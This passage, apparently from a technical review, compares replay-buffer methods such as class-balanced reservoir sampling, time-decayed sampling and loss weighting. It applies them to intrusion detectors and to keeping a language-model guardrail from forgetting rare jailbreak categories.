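|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 12,271 | 270 | 268 | 262 |
| Attack 1 | 1,202 | 270 | 268 | 270 |
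| Attack 2 | 5,000 | 270 | 268 | 270 |
| Attack 3 | 1,500 | 270 | 268 | 270 |
| Attack 4 | 7,200 | 270 | 268 | 268 |
| Attack 5 | 150 | 150 | 160 | 160 |

CBRS takes two slots from every large class, because all five are equally common in the buffer. Attack 1 loses as many slots as benign traffic, although the stream has contained ten times as many benign examples. The extended rule, which Amalapuram and colleagues call ECBRS, also counts how often each class has appeared in the whole stream. It takes slots from the most common class until that class reaches its minimum, and then moves to the next most common. In the example, the minimum for benign traffic is 262, so it loses eight slots and Attack 4 loses two.

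The flaw does not affect Attack 5, the rarest attack. With six classes and 1,500 slots, CBRS keeps every example of a class with fewer than 250, and both rules store all 160 examples of Attack 5. The extended rule protects mid-sized categories such as Attack 1, which have enough examples to become full but are much rarer than benign traffic. Losing two examples out of 270 hardly matters, but the losses could add up as new categories appear.

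The minimum for class i is supposed to be γ(i) = m × w(i), with

w(i) = exp(−n_i) / Σ_j exp(−n_j),

where n_i is the number of examples of class i in the stream so far. This formula breaks down at realistic counts. An exponential turns a difference of 1,000 examples into a factor far too small to matter, so the rarest class gets a weight of almost exactly 1 and all the others get almost exactly 0. In the example, the minimum would be the entire buffer for Attack 5 and zero for benign traffic, not the 262 in the illustration.

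In their experiments, Amalapuram and colleagues replaced the formula with a fixed weight of 0.1, which reserves a tenth of the buffer for each class. This can work with a few classes. With more than ten, an evenly filled buffer would hold less than a tenth for each, and the rule as printed would have no class to take a slot from. An operator with that many classes would have to choose a different minimum.

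The classifiers labelled examples only as attack or benign, but the buffer selected which examples to keep using the original attack categories. The table compares the two rules on seven intrusion benchmarks. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise precision and recall over all thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

| Benchmark | Attack, CBRS | Attack, ECBRS | Benign, CBRS | Benign, ECBRS |
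|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP'99 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.982 |
| NSL-KDD | 0.929 | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.967 |
| CICIDS-2017 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CICIDS-2018 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CTU-13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| AnoShift | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.939 | 0.944 |

Only the differences for benign traffic on KDDCUP'99 and for attacks on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of the same data, are larger than 0.01. Gains were larger on some image datasets in which the researchers had labeled certain classes as "attacks". On CIFAR-10, for example, the attack score rose from 0.883 to 0.953. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the loss rather than in which examples are stored. The researchers also computed a single loss over new and replayed examples together, which they found worked better than the two separate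 losses in the original CBRS.

The scores treat all attacks as one group. SQL injection is such a tiny part of the attacks in CICIDS-2018 that a detector could miss all of it and still score 0.999. The extended rule is meant to help when some attacks are much rarer than others, but these results cannot show whether it reduced forgetting of any particular attack.

Another comparison in the same paper gives stronger support for using category labels at all. It tested maximally interfered retrieval, which replays the stored examples that the next update would damage most, with a randomly filled buffer and with one filled by ECBRS. Using ECBRS instead of random filling raised the method's attack score from 0.737 to 0.994 on CICIDS-2018 and from 0.655 to 0.942 on AnoShift, which covers ten years of traffic. On CICIDS-2018, the method with the random buffer was no better than guessing at ranking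 attacks above benign traffic.

The choice of minimum can also matter. Amalapuram and colleagues varied the fixed weight from 0.1 to 0.9. On CICIDS-2018, the attack score was 0.999 at both 0.1 and 0.9 but fell to 0.927 at 0.5. This pattern is erratic, and each score is an average of only four runs. On AnoShift, where about 90% of the traffic is attacks, a weight of 0.1 gave 0.880 and higher weights gave up to 0.948, so the main result of 0.949 probably used a weight above 0.1. The researchers recommend low weights when most traffic is benign and higher ones when most of it is attacks. Weights as high as 0.9 are hard to interpret, because a buffer cannot reserve 90% of its space for each of several classes.

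### Between equal and proportional shares

An operator may want to give rare attacks more space without giving every category the same amount. Partitioning reservoir sampling, the method that Kim, Jeong and Kim proposed, allows this through a single setting, ρ. The target share of class i is

p_i = n_i^ρ / Σ_j n_j^ρ.

When ρ is 1, each class's share of the buffer is proportional to its share of the stream, as in reservoir sampling, and when ρ is 0, all classes get equal shares. At 0.5, the buffer in the earlier example would have targets of about 737 benign prompts, 245 role-play jailbreaks and 17 encoded prompts. In tests with values from −1 to 1, accuracy was best near 0 and declined in both directions, so a compromise between equal and proportional shares brought no benefit on those images.

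The method also handles examples with several labels, such as an encoded prompt that is also a role-play jailbreak. When a class exceeds its target, the algorithm removes one of that class's examples, if possible one that doesn't also belong to a class below its target. CBRS lacks this step because it assumes that every example has exactly one class.

Kim and colleagues tested their method with a buffer of 2,000 and about 35,000 training images, and reported results by class size. Compared with reservoir sampling, it raised F1 from 14.5 to 34.5 out of 100 on classes with fewer than 200 training images and from 47.8 to 52.5 on mid-sized classes, but lowered it from 67.0 to 65.4 on classes with more than 900. A network that trained once through all the data in shuffled order, which had no forgetting to overcome, scored only 12.7 on the rare classes. Much of the gain therefore came from correcting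 the imbalance.

*Rethinking Experience Replay* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler approach that changes only which example leaves the buffer. New examples enter with probability m/n, as in reservoir sampling, but they replace a random example from the most common class. A rare example that gets in is safe for as long as its class stays small. However, the method does not favour rare examples on arrival. If the 50 encoded prompts were spread evenly through the 100,000, the buffer would keep about three on average, with a 6% chance of keeping none. Reservoir sampling would keep 0.5 on average, with a 60% chance of keeping none, while CBRS would keep all 50. If the prompts all arrived near the end, the method would do hardly any better than reservoir sampling.

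This change added only 0.4 to 1.7 points of accuracy with a 200-slot buffer on standard image streams. The classes in those streams were equally common, so the tests provide little evidence about rare classes. They still suggest that an operator should check what "balanced" means in a software library before relying on it, because a method that balances only removals lacks the guarantee of CBRS.

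### Choosing by diversity or uncertainty

Some methods choose examples by their effect on the classifier, without counting categories. Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, start from the condition that an update should not increase the loss on any earlier example. If g is the gradient of the loss on the new data and g_i is the gradient on an old example, a small step does not increase the old example's loss as long as g · g_i ≥ 0. Each old example therefore limits the permitted updates, and two examples with nearly the same gradient impose nearly the same limit. Storing both would add little, so the method looks for examples whose gradients point in different directions.

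Finding the best set exactly is slow. A faster version compares each new example's gradient with those of ten random examples in the buffer. Once the buffer is full, a new example can enter only if its gradient points away from all ten, and it tends to replace a stored example that resembles others. On MNIST streams in which one pair of digits had ten times as many images as each of the other pairs, this version averaged 78.0% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for reservoir sampling.

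The method did less well on the more uneven streams in the table of image results above. It did better than reservoir sampling on three datasets, though only barely on one, and worse than CBRS on all four. It also took 10 to 15 times as long per batch as CBRS and needed extra storage of 8 to 36 times the space taken by the examples. Amalapuram and colleagues tried using gradients to choose which example to replace within a class and found that training took 15 to 86 times as long, without a significant gain. Where category labels exist, using them to choose examples appears to work better and take less time and storage.

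Another option is to keep examples that are difficult for the classifier. Buzzega and colleagues use balanced removal and preferentially discard low-loss examples, which the network has already learned well. This raised accuracy from 52.8% to 59.2% on CIFAR-10, but by less than 1.5 points on the other two datasets they tested it on.

*Prior-free Balanced Replay* (Liu, Liu and Cui, 2024) keeps examples the network is uncertain about. It measures uncertainty by running each example through the network several times, randomly switching off different units, and checking how much the predictions disagree. The network tends to be less certain about examples from rare classes, so this method should favour those classes without needing class counts. On a class-imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with a buffer of 200 examples, it reached 51.0% accuracy, compared with 44.8% for random selection.

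That gain depended on a special last layer that ignores the length of the feature vectors. With an ordinary last layer, accuracy was 33.7% with uncertainty and 33.2% without. With a 500-slot buffer, plain experience replay reached 56.0%, compared with 54.6% for the full method. The approach also has a security weakness, because the buffer would omit any attack that the classifier confidently mistakes for harmless traffic.

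### Variety within a category

CBRS keeps a random sample of each full class, so an unusual form of an attack stays as rare within its category as it was in the stream. It can disappear from the buffer even when the category has many stored examples. To reduce this risk, *D-CBRS* groups the examples of a full class into clusters and removes examples from the largest cluster first.

To test D-CBRS, the researchers merged pairs of MNIST digits at random, so that each of five classes contained two different digits. They made the classes uneven in size and used a buffer of 500 examples. When D-CBRS was given the original digit labels, it reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for CBRS. When it used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to find the groups instead, it reached 79.7%, compared with 75.2%. The improvement on Fashion-MNIST was smaller, from 70.9% to 72.9%, and the confidence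 intervals overlapped. Without merging, the classes had less variety to preserve, and D-CBRS scored about two points below CBRS on both datasets, within the margin of error.

Clustering takes extra computation, and k-means may suit prompts less well than simple images. It also groups prompts only by the similarities it can detect, so two encoded prompts might form a cluster because both contain Base64, even though one asks for malware and the other for instructions to make a weapon.

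### Missing and wrong labels

Class balancing also lost its large advantage in the tests with merged classes, where the labels were too coarse. CBRS balanced the three broad classes, but the imbalance lay within them. *D-CBRS* reports 72.7% for CBRS and 73.7% for plain reservoir sampling when the digits were merged into three classes, and 72.8% and 75.8% on Fashion-MNIST. Both differences are within the margin of error.

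A guardrail with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels is in a similar position. In the running example, CBRS would give each label 500 slots. Each of the 10,000 unsafe prompts would have a 5% chance of being in the buffer, so the buffer would keep 2.5 encoded prompts on average, with an 8% chance of keeping none. This improves on reservoir sampling only because unsafe prompts as a whole are less common than safe ones.

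Wrong labels can do more harm than missing ones. If an annotator mislabels an encoded prompt as benign, it competes with 90,000 benign prompts for about 475 slots, so the buffer will almost certainly drop it. If the buffer does keep it, each replay teaches the classifier to let such prompts through.

Errors in the other direction are more common because there are so many benign prompts. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 0.1% of them as encoded prompts. The category then contains 90 harmless prompts and 50 real attacks. This total of 140 is still below the threshold of 333, so CBRS keeps every example, and 64% of the stored "attacks" are harmless. Reservoir sampling would keep only about one of the 90. Because CBRS keeps every example in a rare category, it also keeps the mislabeled ones, and replay repeats those errors at each update.

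Labelling mistakes can also create extra categories. If a model labels the same attack "Base64" on some days and "encoded text" on others, CBRS treats these as two classes and gives each a full share of the buffer. That attack then takes up more space than intended, which leaves less for every other category.

Methods that select unusual examples may be even more vulnerable to bad labels. A mislabelled prompt tends to have a high loss and a gradient unlike those of its neighbours, so it looks worth keeping. Aljundi and colleagues explicitly exclude cases where the same input has different labels. Amalapuram and colleagues assume fully labelled data and acknowledge that developers of real intrusion detectors may not have such data.

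Labels are easiest to check in the categories where checking matters most. A category covered by the guarantee has, by definition, few examples, and the buffer holds all of them. In this example, an analyst could find all 90 errors by reading 140 prompts. Finding encoded prompts that annotators had marked as benign would be much harder, because they would be among 90,000 others.

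## Letting old examples fade

A class-balanced buffer keeps every example of a small enough category, however old. Some of those examples stop being correct or useful, so an operator may want stored data to fade with age. But fading the whole buffer at the same rate can remove every example of an attack within months of its last appearance. The buffer can drop old examples without losing whole categories if age affects only which examples represent a category, not how much space the category gets.

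### Why old examples lose their value

Harmless traffic changes as people find new uses for a system, so a buffer full of last year's benign prompts poorly represents this year's. If an operator starts to forbid something it used to allow, the stored examples of it have the wrong label. Attack variants also fall out of use, for instance when a software maker fixes the flaw they relied on, and their examples then take up space that could hold examples of variants still in use.

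Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, measured the harm from outdated labels. They simulated a user who likes some kinds of image and dislikes others. The kinds arrived one after another, and in some sequences the user later changed their mind about certain kinds. Each of the two labels had a buffer of 2,000 examples. One version never replaced anything once the buffer was full, and another always took in new examples. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a network retrained offline after each batch, averaged over five image datasets.

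| Method | Fixed labels | Changing labels |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 54 | 56 |
| Never replace | 93 | 59 |
| Always take new examples | 91 | 79 |
| Reactive subspace buffer | 98 | 96 |

When labels changed, replay from a buffer that never replaced its examples barely helped. Always adding new examples to the buffer helped more, but it pushed out older kinds of image because the buffer reserved space for each of the two labels but not for each kind of image within them. A guardrail with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels has the same problem.

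The reactive subspace buffer, Korycki and Krawczyk's own method, did best. It groups similar examples into clusters and changes a cluster's label when enough new examples nearby carry the other label. It therefore responds to evidence that a label is wrong, whereas age is only a rough sign of this. An operator who knows that a policy has changed can likewise relabel or delete the affected examples without waiting for them to fade. Labels also change less in most security traffic than in the experiment, since a request for malware does not become harmless over time.

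### Exponential decay and half-life

The most common decay rule gives an example of age a the weight

w(a) = e^(−λa) = 2^(−a/h),

where λ is the decay rate and h = ln 2 / λ is the half-life, the time in which the weight falls by half. With a half-life of four weeks, an example has a weight of 0.84 after one week, 0.5 after four and 0.25 after eight.

Suppose encoded prompts arrive at two a week. Each week multiplies the old weights by r = 2^(−1/4), or about 0.841, so the category's total weight settles at

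2 × (1 + r + r² + …) = 2 / (1 − r) ≈ 12.6.

If the attack then disappears for 26 weeks (6.5 half-lives), the total falls to 12.6 × 2^(−6.5), or about 0.14. If each example's weight is its chance of still being in the buffer, there is an 87% chance that no encoded prompts are left.

Competition for space makes this worse. If 1,000 labelled prompts arrive each week, the total weight of all prompts settles near 6,285. A 1,000-slot buffer can hold only 16% of that. On average, it contains about two encoded prompts while the attack is active and 0.02 after 26 weeks without the attack.

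### Sampling with a bias towards recent data

*Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management* (Hentschel, Haas and Tian, 2019) describes how to maintain a sample that follows a chosen decay rule. Each example's chance of being in the sample must be proportional to its weight under that rule. With a four-week half-life, an example four weeks older than another must be half as likely to be in the sample.

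The simplest scheme, Bernoulli time-biased sampling (B-TBS), adds every new example to the sample and, at each time step, keeps each stored one with probability e^(−λ). This gives exactly the right decay, but the sample grows and shrinks with traffic. If b examples arrive per step, its average size settles at b/(1 − e^(−λ)).

Targeted-size sampling (T-TBS) aims for a sample of n examples by accepting only a fraction of new ones, q = n(1 − e^(−λ))/b. When the sample has n examples, as many enter as leave on average. The operator must know b in advance, and b must stay constant. Even then, the sample occasionally becomes far larger than intended.

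Reservoir-based sampling (R-TBS) keeps at most n examples. It tracks W, the total decayed weight of everything that has arrived, and keeps an example of age a with probability min(1, n/W) × w(a). The resulting sample size is often fractional. A sample of size 3.6, for instance, consists of three full examples and a fourth that appears with probability 0.6.

| Scheme | Decay | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
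| Ordinary reservoir sampling | None | Never above n |
| B-TBS | Exact | Depends on traffic |
| T-TBS | Exact | n on average, if traffic is steady |
| R-TBS | Exact for exponential decay | Never above n |

These schemes measure an example's age in elapsed time. Some earlier methods counted how many examples had arrived since, so a burst of traffic could push out older data early.

Under R-TBS, the sample shrinks when new data stop arriving. Hentschel and colleagues see this as useful, because an operator can tell from a very small sample that there is too little new data to retrain on. For a rare attack, the shrinking is harmful, because the classifier depends most on stored examples when the traffic has stopped supplying new ones.

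### How time-biased samples performed

Hentschel and colleagues compared R-TBS with a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent examples, and with a uniform sample of all past data. In one test, a classifier assigned each point to one of 100 classes by a vote among the nearest stored examples. Half the classes were five times as common as the other half, and the two halves periodically swapped frequencies. Each batch had 100 examples, each sample held 1,000, and the half-life for R-TBS was about ten batches.

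The table gives error rates in percent when ten "normal" batches alternated with ten "abnormal" ones, and when the normal periods lasted 30 batches. "Worst tenth" is the average error over the worst 10% of batches.

| Sample | 10 normal, 10 abnormal | Worst tenth | 30 normal, 10 abnormal | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TBS | 15.3 | 21.3 | 14.4 | 25.2 |
| Sliding window | 17.1 | 41.7 | 15.9 | 38.3 |
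| Uniform | 25.4 | 34.8 | 19.0 | 35.8 |

The sliding window was almost as accurate as R-TBS on average. But when an old pattern returned after ten batches, the window no longer held enough examples of it, and the error rate jumped to about 40%. Average accuracy can hide this kind of failure, which is what matters when an old attack comes back.

The difference between the methods was smaller on text. On 1,500 newsgroup messages, where a simulated user's interests changed every 300 messages, the error rate was 26.2% with R-TBS, 28.7% with a sliding window and 29.1% with a uniform sample. In the worst fifth of batches, the uniform sample had a slightly lower error rate than R-TBS (42.5% against 43.2%).

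In a regression test, R-TBS had a lower mean squared error than the sliding window (3.43 against 4.16), even though its sample settled at 1,051 examples while the window held 1,600.

These results favour gradual fading over a sharp cut-off, but they are weaker evidence about attacks that disappear. In the test with 100 classes, the rarer half kept arriving, and the longest wait for an old pattern to return was 30 batches, or about three half-lives. The encoded prompts in the example above were absent for 6.5 half-lives.

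### Choosing a half-life from the longest silence

An operator can work backwards from how long an attack might stay away. Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2018), in *Temporally-Biased Sampling for Online Model Management*, give a formula for this. Suppose N examples arrived k time steps ago, and the operator wants at least one to survive with probability P. If examples leave the sample independently, each must survive with probability s = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/N), so the decay rate must be

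λ = −ln(s) / k.

The paper's example has 1,000 items from 150 steps ago and sets P to 0.01, which gives λ ≈ 0.077 and a half-life of nine steps. At that decay rate, there is only a 1% chance of keeping at least one of those items. A 99% chance would require a λ of about 0.036, or a half-life of 19 steps.

Rare attacks need slower decay because they start with fewer examples. If 50 encoded prompts arrived 26 weeks ago, a half-life of 6.3 weeks gives a 95% chance of keeping at least one, provided the buffer has room. Keeping an average of 20 takes a half-life of nearly 20 weeks, or 39 weeks if the attack might not recur for a year.

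If the whole buffer shared one half-life, benign prompts would also take 39 weeks to lose half their weight. A half-life long enough to protect rare attacks would remove much of the benefit of decay for everything else.

### Category shares first, age second

The conflict comes from letting age decide two things at once, how much space a category gets and which of its examples fill that space. An operator can separate them with one change to class-balancing reservoir sampling, which already sets the shares. That method accepts new examples of a full category with a probability that falls as more of them arrive. The modified rule uses a constant probability q instead:

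1. If the category is not full, store the new example, as before.
2. If it is full, accept the new example with probability q and overwrite a random stored example of the same category. Otherwise, discard the new example.
3. Never remove an example just because time has passed.

In a full category with a steady share of m_c slots, each new arrival removes any given stored example with probability q/m_c. After k further arrivals, the example is still there with probability (1 − q/m_c)^k, or about e^(−qk/m_c). That is exponential decay with a half-life of m_c × ln 2 / q arrivals. If the category receives R examples a week, a half-life of h weeks requires

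q = m_c × ln 2 / (h × R).

Suppose 1,000 prompts arrive each week for two years, of which 898 are benign, 100 are role-play jailbreaks and two are encoded, but the encoded prompts stop for the last 26 weeks. The 1,000-slot buffer then holds all 156 encoded prompts and about 422 examples from each of the other two categories. A four-week half-life requires q ≈ 0.73 for role-play and 0.08 for benign prompts. About 211 of the 422 role-play examples would then come from the last four weeks, compared with about 16 under the original method. Decay doesn't remove any encoded prompts, because their category never fills up.

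If a full category receives no new examples, its stored examples stay as they are. A burst of traffic in one full category speeds up decay only in that category, but the operator would have to lower q to keep the same half-life, measured in weeks.

Running R-TBS separately in each category would not preserve the encoded prompts. An R-TBS sample can shrink as the total weight falls, so the encoded prompts would dwindle to an average of 0.14 even in a section reserved for them.

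This rule is derived, and no published study appears to have tested class balancing and time decay together on a language-model safety classifier. The closest methods give each class its own queue. *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning* (2018) describes a version in which a new example replaces the oldest stored example of the same class, so a class keeps its stored examples when new ones stop arriving. Malialis, Panayiotou and Polycarpou (2020), in *Online Learning with Adaptive Rebalancing in Nonstationary Environments*, also keep the newest examples of each class, but adjust the queue lengths so that the classes stay equal in size. They report that this learned faster and performed better than competing methods on changing, imbalanced streams. Their method handles only two classes, so the result supports the general idea but is only weak evidence for how well it would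 work in a buffer with dozens of attack categories.

The rule still lets older variants within a category fade. A role-play variant that disappeared 26 weeks ago would lose nearly all its examples under a four-week half-life, even though the role-play category kept its full share. Korycki and Krawczyk saw this effect when always accepting new examples pushed out older kinds of image. An operator can use a longer half-life for attacks with many variants or divide them into narrower categories, but each category would then get fewer slots.

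### Other ways to protect rare attacks

A minimum count per category is easier to add to an existing system. The buffer decays as usual but never removes the last 20 examples of any category. This keeps every category in the buffer, but 40 categories would reserve 800 of 1,000 slots. If the 20 remaining examples are the newest, they may also be near-copies from a single campaign.

Slower decay can also help. The table shows the total weight of a category that supplied two examples a week for a long time and then stopped supplying any. The last row uses quadratic decay, w(a) = (11/(11 + a))², with a in weeks, which Hentschel and colleagues found worked well in their experiments. An example's weight halves in about 4.6 weeks but then falls much more slowly than under exponential decay.

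| Decay rule | When it stops | 13 weeks later | 26 weeks later | 52 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 4 weeks | 12.6 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Half-life of 26 weeks | 76 | 54 | 38 | 19 |
| Quadratic | 23 | 10 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

With quadratic decay, recent data still dominates, but old examples fade less quickly. These weights are not counts of examples in a full buffer, though. If all traffic follows the same quadratic rule, the 1,000-slot buffer from the earlier example would hold about 0.6 encoded prompts on average after 26 weeks without new ones. That is far more than 0.02, but the buffer would still be more likely than not to hold none.

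An operator could instead use a 26-week half-life only for attacks and keep the four-week half-life for benign traffic. Uncorrelated bagging, an older method described by Malialis and colleagues, goes further. It trains on every example of the rare class seen so far but only on recent examples of the common one. They object that its store grows without limit and that it assumes the rare class never changes.

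Different half-lives can also cause false alarms. If the buffer keeps old Base64 attacks but drops the harmless Base64 prompts from the same period, the classifier learns from replay that Base64 itself is a sign of an attack. The harmless prompts that most resemble a rare attack therefore need similar protection from decay.

Finally, an operator can keep every example but make each one less likely to be replayed as it ages. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) describes an efficient way to do this. The data stay on disk in their original order, and several pointers move through them, each supplying one old example per step. Occasional random jumps back to other positions control how often the network sees examples of each age.

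Storing every example makes fading reversible, because an operator can raise the weight of an old attack that reappears, but the classifier can still forget the attack in the meantime. In the running example with a four-week half-life, 10,000 replayed prompts would include about 20 encoded prompts while the attack was active, but an average of only 0.2 after 26 weeks without new examples. Training could avoid this by choosing the category first and then using age to choose an example within it. Storing everything also costs more than keeping a small buffer and may conflict with limits on how long an operator can keep users' prompts.

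### An intrusion detector that forgets on purpose

Strategic Selection and Forgetting (SSF) removes old examples when they no longer match current traffic, whatever their age. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection*, describe each update in four steps:

1. The detector scores every new flow and every stored one. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, checks whether the two sets of scores differ significantly.
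2. An optimisation procedure picks the stored flows whose scores best match the new distribution, and then the new flows needed to fill the gaps.
3. If the test found no drift, the buffer swaps out only as many flows as analysts can label. If it found drift, the buffer drops every stored flow that the procedure did not pick. New flows take their place, and the detector itself labels those that the analysts cannot get to.
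4. The detector trains on the updated buffer, with extra weight on the new flows.

Zhang and colleagues tested SSF on two public intrusion datasets, with human labels for only 1% of new traffic. On NSL-KDD, it reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for experience replay with a random buffer. On UNSW-NB15, the figures were 90.3% and 83.7%.

Deliberate forgetting accounts for only part of this gain. The table compares the full method with a version that always dropped exactly as many old flows as analysts could label.

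| Dataset | Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | Full SSF | 90.5 | 89.2 | 94.8 |
| NSL-KDD | Without strategic forgetting | 89.1 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Full SSF | 90.3 | 89.1 | 93.9 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Without strategic forgetting | 89.3 | 86.6 | 95.5 |

Forgetting added 1.4 points of accuracy on NSL-KDD and 1.0 on UNSW-NB15. Choosing new flows carefully instead of at random added 2.7 and 3.7 points respectively. On UNSW-NB15, forgetting also lowered recall by 1.6 points, so the detector missed more attacks, though it raised fewer false alarms.

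The labels are only "normal" and "abnormal", so the results cannot show which attacks the detector missed. Rare attacks are a concern because SSF represents each flow only by the detector's score when it decides what to drop. If the SQL injections in the buffer have the same score as thousands of flooding attacks, SSF treats them as interchangeable and can drop every SQL injection without changing the distribution of scores. An operator could reduce this risk by applying the method separately within each attack category, if analysts have recorded the categories. The detector's own labels add another risk, because an attack it mistakes for normal traffic can enter the buffer as "normal".

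### When successful avoidance empties the buffer

A buffer can also lose its rare examples because a system is working well. *Hazard Compression*, a 2026 paper, reports such a case in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and stores its past experience in a buffer. In this case, a diffusion model trained on the buffer generated extra synthetic experience, and a penalty discouraged the agent from breaking a safety limit.

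As the agent learned to avoid hazards, examples of them disappeared from the buffer. Periodic retraining on the remaining data made the diffusion model forget what hazards looked like, and a measure of how well it reproduced them fell from 13.3% to 0.6%. Adding a separate memory for rare hazardous events raised the measure to 8.6% and reduced violations by 99.8% on a simulated movement task with a speed limit. On a second task, the measure stayed high and an unstable penalty caused the failure, so forgetting does not explain every such failure.

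In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) address a similar problem in a model closer to a safety classifier, a network that predicts whether a four-legged robot is about to fall. They warn that the network could forget earlier kinds of failure as the robot improves and falls become rare. They therefore store safe and unsafe moments in separate buffers and draw a fixed proportion of every training batch from each buffer.

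A guardrail blocking an attack is only partly comparable to a reinforcement-learning agent avoiding a hazard. The agent produces its own data, so avoiding a hazard directly removes it from that data. A guardrail does not control what attackers send, and it still receives the prompts it blocks, which the operator can log. Blocking removes attacks from the training data as directly only if the operator trains solely on prompts the guardrail let through.

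If attackers give up a method that keeps failing, its examples gradually fade from the buffer, the classifier forgets them, and the method works again for anyone who retries it. No experiment described here has measured this cycle in a guardrail, but an attack may be absent from traffic because the defence is working. Time decay would still discard its examples. It is safer to retire an attack category only when an analyst has a specific reason, such as a fix to the software it targeted.

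## Mixing and weighting old and new examples in training

How much an old example in the buffer affects the classifier depends on how often training draws it and how heavily its error counts in the loss. An operator can compensate for a category's rarity by adjusting the buffer's contents, the sampling rate, or the loss weight. These corrections multiply, so the operator has to track them together.

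### One training step

Each training step takes one batch of new examples and one from the buffer, computes the average loss on each, and updates the classifier to reduce a weighted sum of the two:

L = (1 − α) L_new + α L_replay,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the old examples count. The plain sum described earlier, which Buzzega and colleagues use, weights the two losses equally. Other researchers keep a weight of 1 on the new data and multiply the replay loss by λ, so that α = λ/(1 + λ). *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) uses λ = 10 to minimise forgetting in a small language model fine-tuned on mathematical text. That gives the old data about 91% of the total weight.

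Another option is to set the weight on new data to 1/C, where C is the number of classes seen so far. This weights every class equally when classes arrive one at a time, as in many image experiments. It suits security traffic poorly because new data there contain many attack categories at once, but with 40 categories seen so far, they would get only 2.5% of the weight.

The operator can also merge the two batches and average the loss over all the examples. With n new examples and r replayed ones, the replay weight α is then r/(n + r), which is replay's share of the merged batch. The corrections below require counting how often each category appears across the new and replayed examples, and merging makes this easier.

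For language models, replay's share of the batch can differ greatly from its share of the loss, because the loss usually averages over the tokens the model must predict. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) replayed mathematics problems while teaching a model law. The mathematics problems made up 1% of the input tokens but about 11% of the tokens that counted towards the loss, because the legal questions had very short answers. A guardrail that writes an explanation before its verdict could have a similar mismatch if some categories need longer explanations than others.

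### How much replay to use

Kleiman and colleagues tested three replay shares on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, using a store of 500 mathematics examples. Before the legal training, the model scored 74.8% on mathematics and 35.2% on law. The table gives its accuracy afterwards, averaged over three runs.

| Replay, share of input | Replay, share of loss tokens | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
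| None | 0% | 70.9 | 90.2 |
| 1% | 11% | 74.5 | 89.7 |
| 5% | 38% | 74.9 | 89.0 |
| 10% | 56% | 75.8 | 88.8 |

The smallest share of replay recovered nearly all the lost ability in mathematics and lowered the law score by about half a point. Raising the share to 10% added little more than a point in mathematics and lowered the law score by another point. The replayed examples were added to the legal data, so they also increased the total amount of training.

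When the training budget is fixed, replay takes the place of new data. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained language models further on legal or German text with replay shares from 10% to 65%. More replay reduced forgetting but slowed learning of the new material. They also compared how much the model forgot in each category of old text with and without replay. The slope between the two would be 1 if replay left the differences between categories intact and 0 if it removed them. On German, the slope was 0.93 with 17% replay and 0.78 with 32%, so the categories most forgotten without replay were still the most forgotten with it.

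Their own method fills each batch with the highest-scoring half of a pool of old and new examples. An old example's score is its current loss minus its loss under the original model, which measures how much the model has forgotten it. A new example's score is its current loss minus its loss under a model already specialised in the new material. This method reduced the slope to 0.39 with an average replay share of 24%. Each result comes from a single run, and the method requires training the specialised model first and scoring every candidate.

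The same score could direct a safety classifier's replay towards the attack categories it is forgetting. Subtracting the original loss should also keep many mislabelled examples from dominating replay, because the original model already had a high loss on them. But a rare attack can be selected only if it is in the candidate pool, so the operator would still need to draw candidates by category.

Other results suggest that no single ratio suits every task. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that 10% replay still preserved a substantial amount of earlier knowledge. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), some replay also improved performance on the new task. The benefit was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much new data for instruction-following, but only 1.09 times as much for code. In *CapTrack* (2026), adding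 general data to legal fine-tuning reduced forgetting of some abilities and increased it for others, particularly in measures of behaviour. An operator should therefore replay examples of the attacks the classifier must remember, since general old data may not protect them.

All these experiments used general-purpose language models. For a guardrail, shares of 1% to 10% are a reasonable place to start testing, but the right share also depends on how many rare categories have to fit within it.

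### Weights and logit adjustment

Even with replay, some categories will be rarer than others in the training batches. Three common corrections use either n_c, the number of training examples in category c, or π_c, the fraction of training examples in that category.

Inverse-frequency weighting multiplies the loss on each example by w_c = 1/π_c, where π_c is the fraction of examples in category c. If one category has a hundredth as many examples as another, each of its examples gets a hundred times the weight, so the two categories have equal total weight.

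Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that this goes too far, because additional examples of a common category increasingly resemble those already collected. They assume that a category contains N distinct examples and set β = (N − 1)/N. The jth example then adds β^(j−1) to the "effective number" of examples, and the weight is the inverse of the total:

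w_c = (1 − β) / (1 − β^(n_c)).

The weights are rescaled to add up to the number of categories. When β is 0, all categories get equal weight, and as β approaches 1, the weights approach inverse frequency. In the running example of 90,000 benign and 50 encoded prompts, inverse frequency gives each encoded prompt 1,800 times the weight of a benign one. With β = 0.999, the ratio is only about 20.

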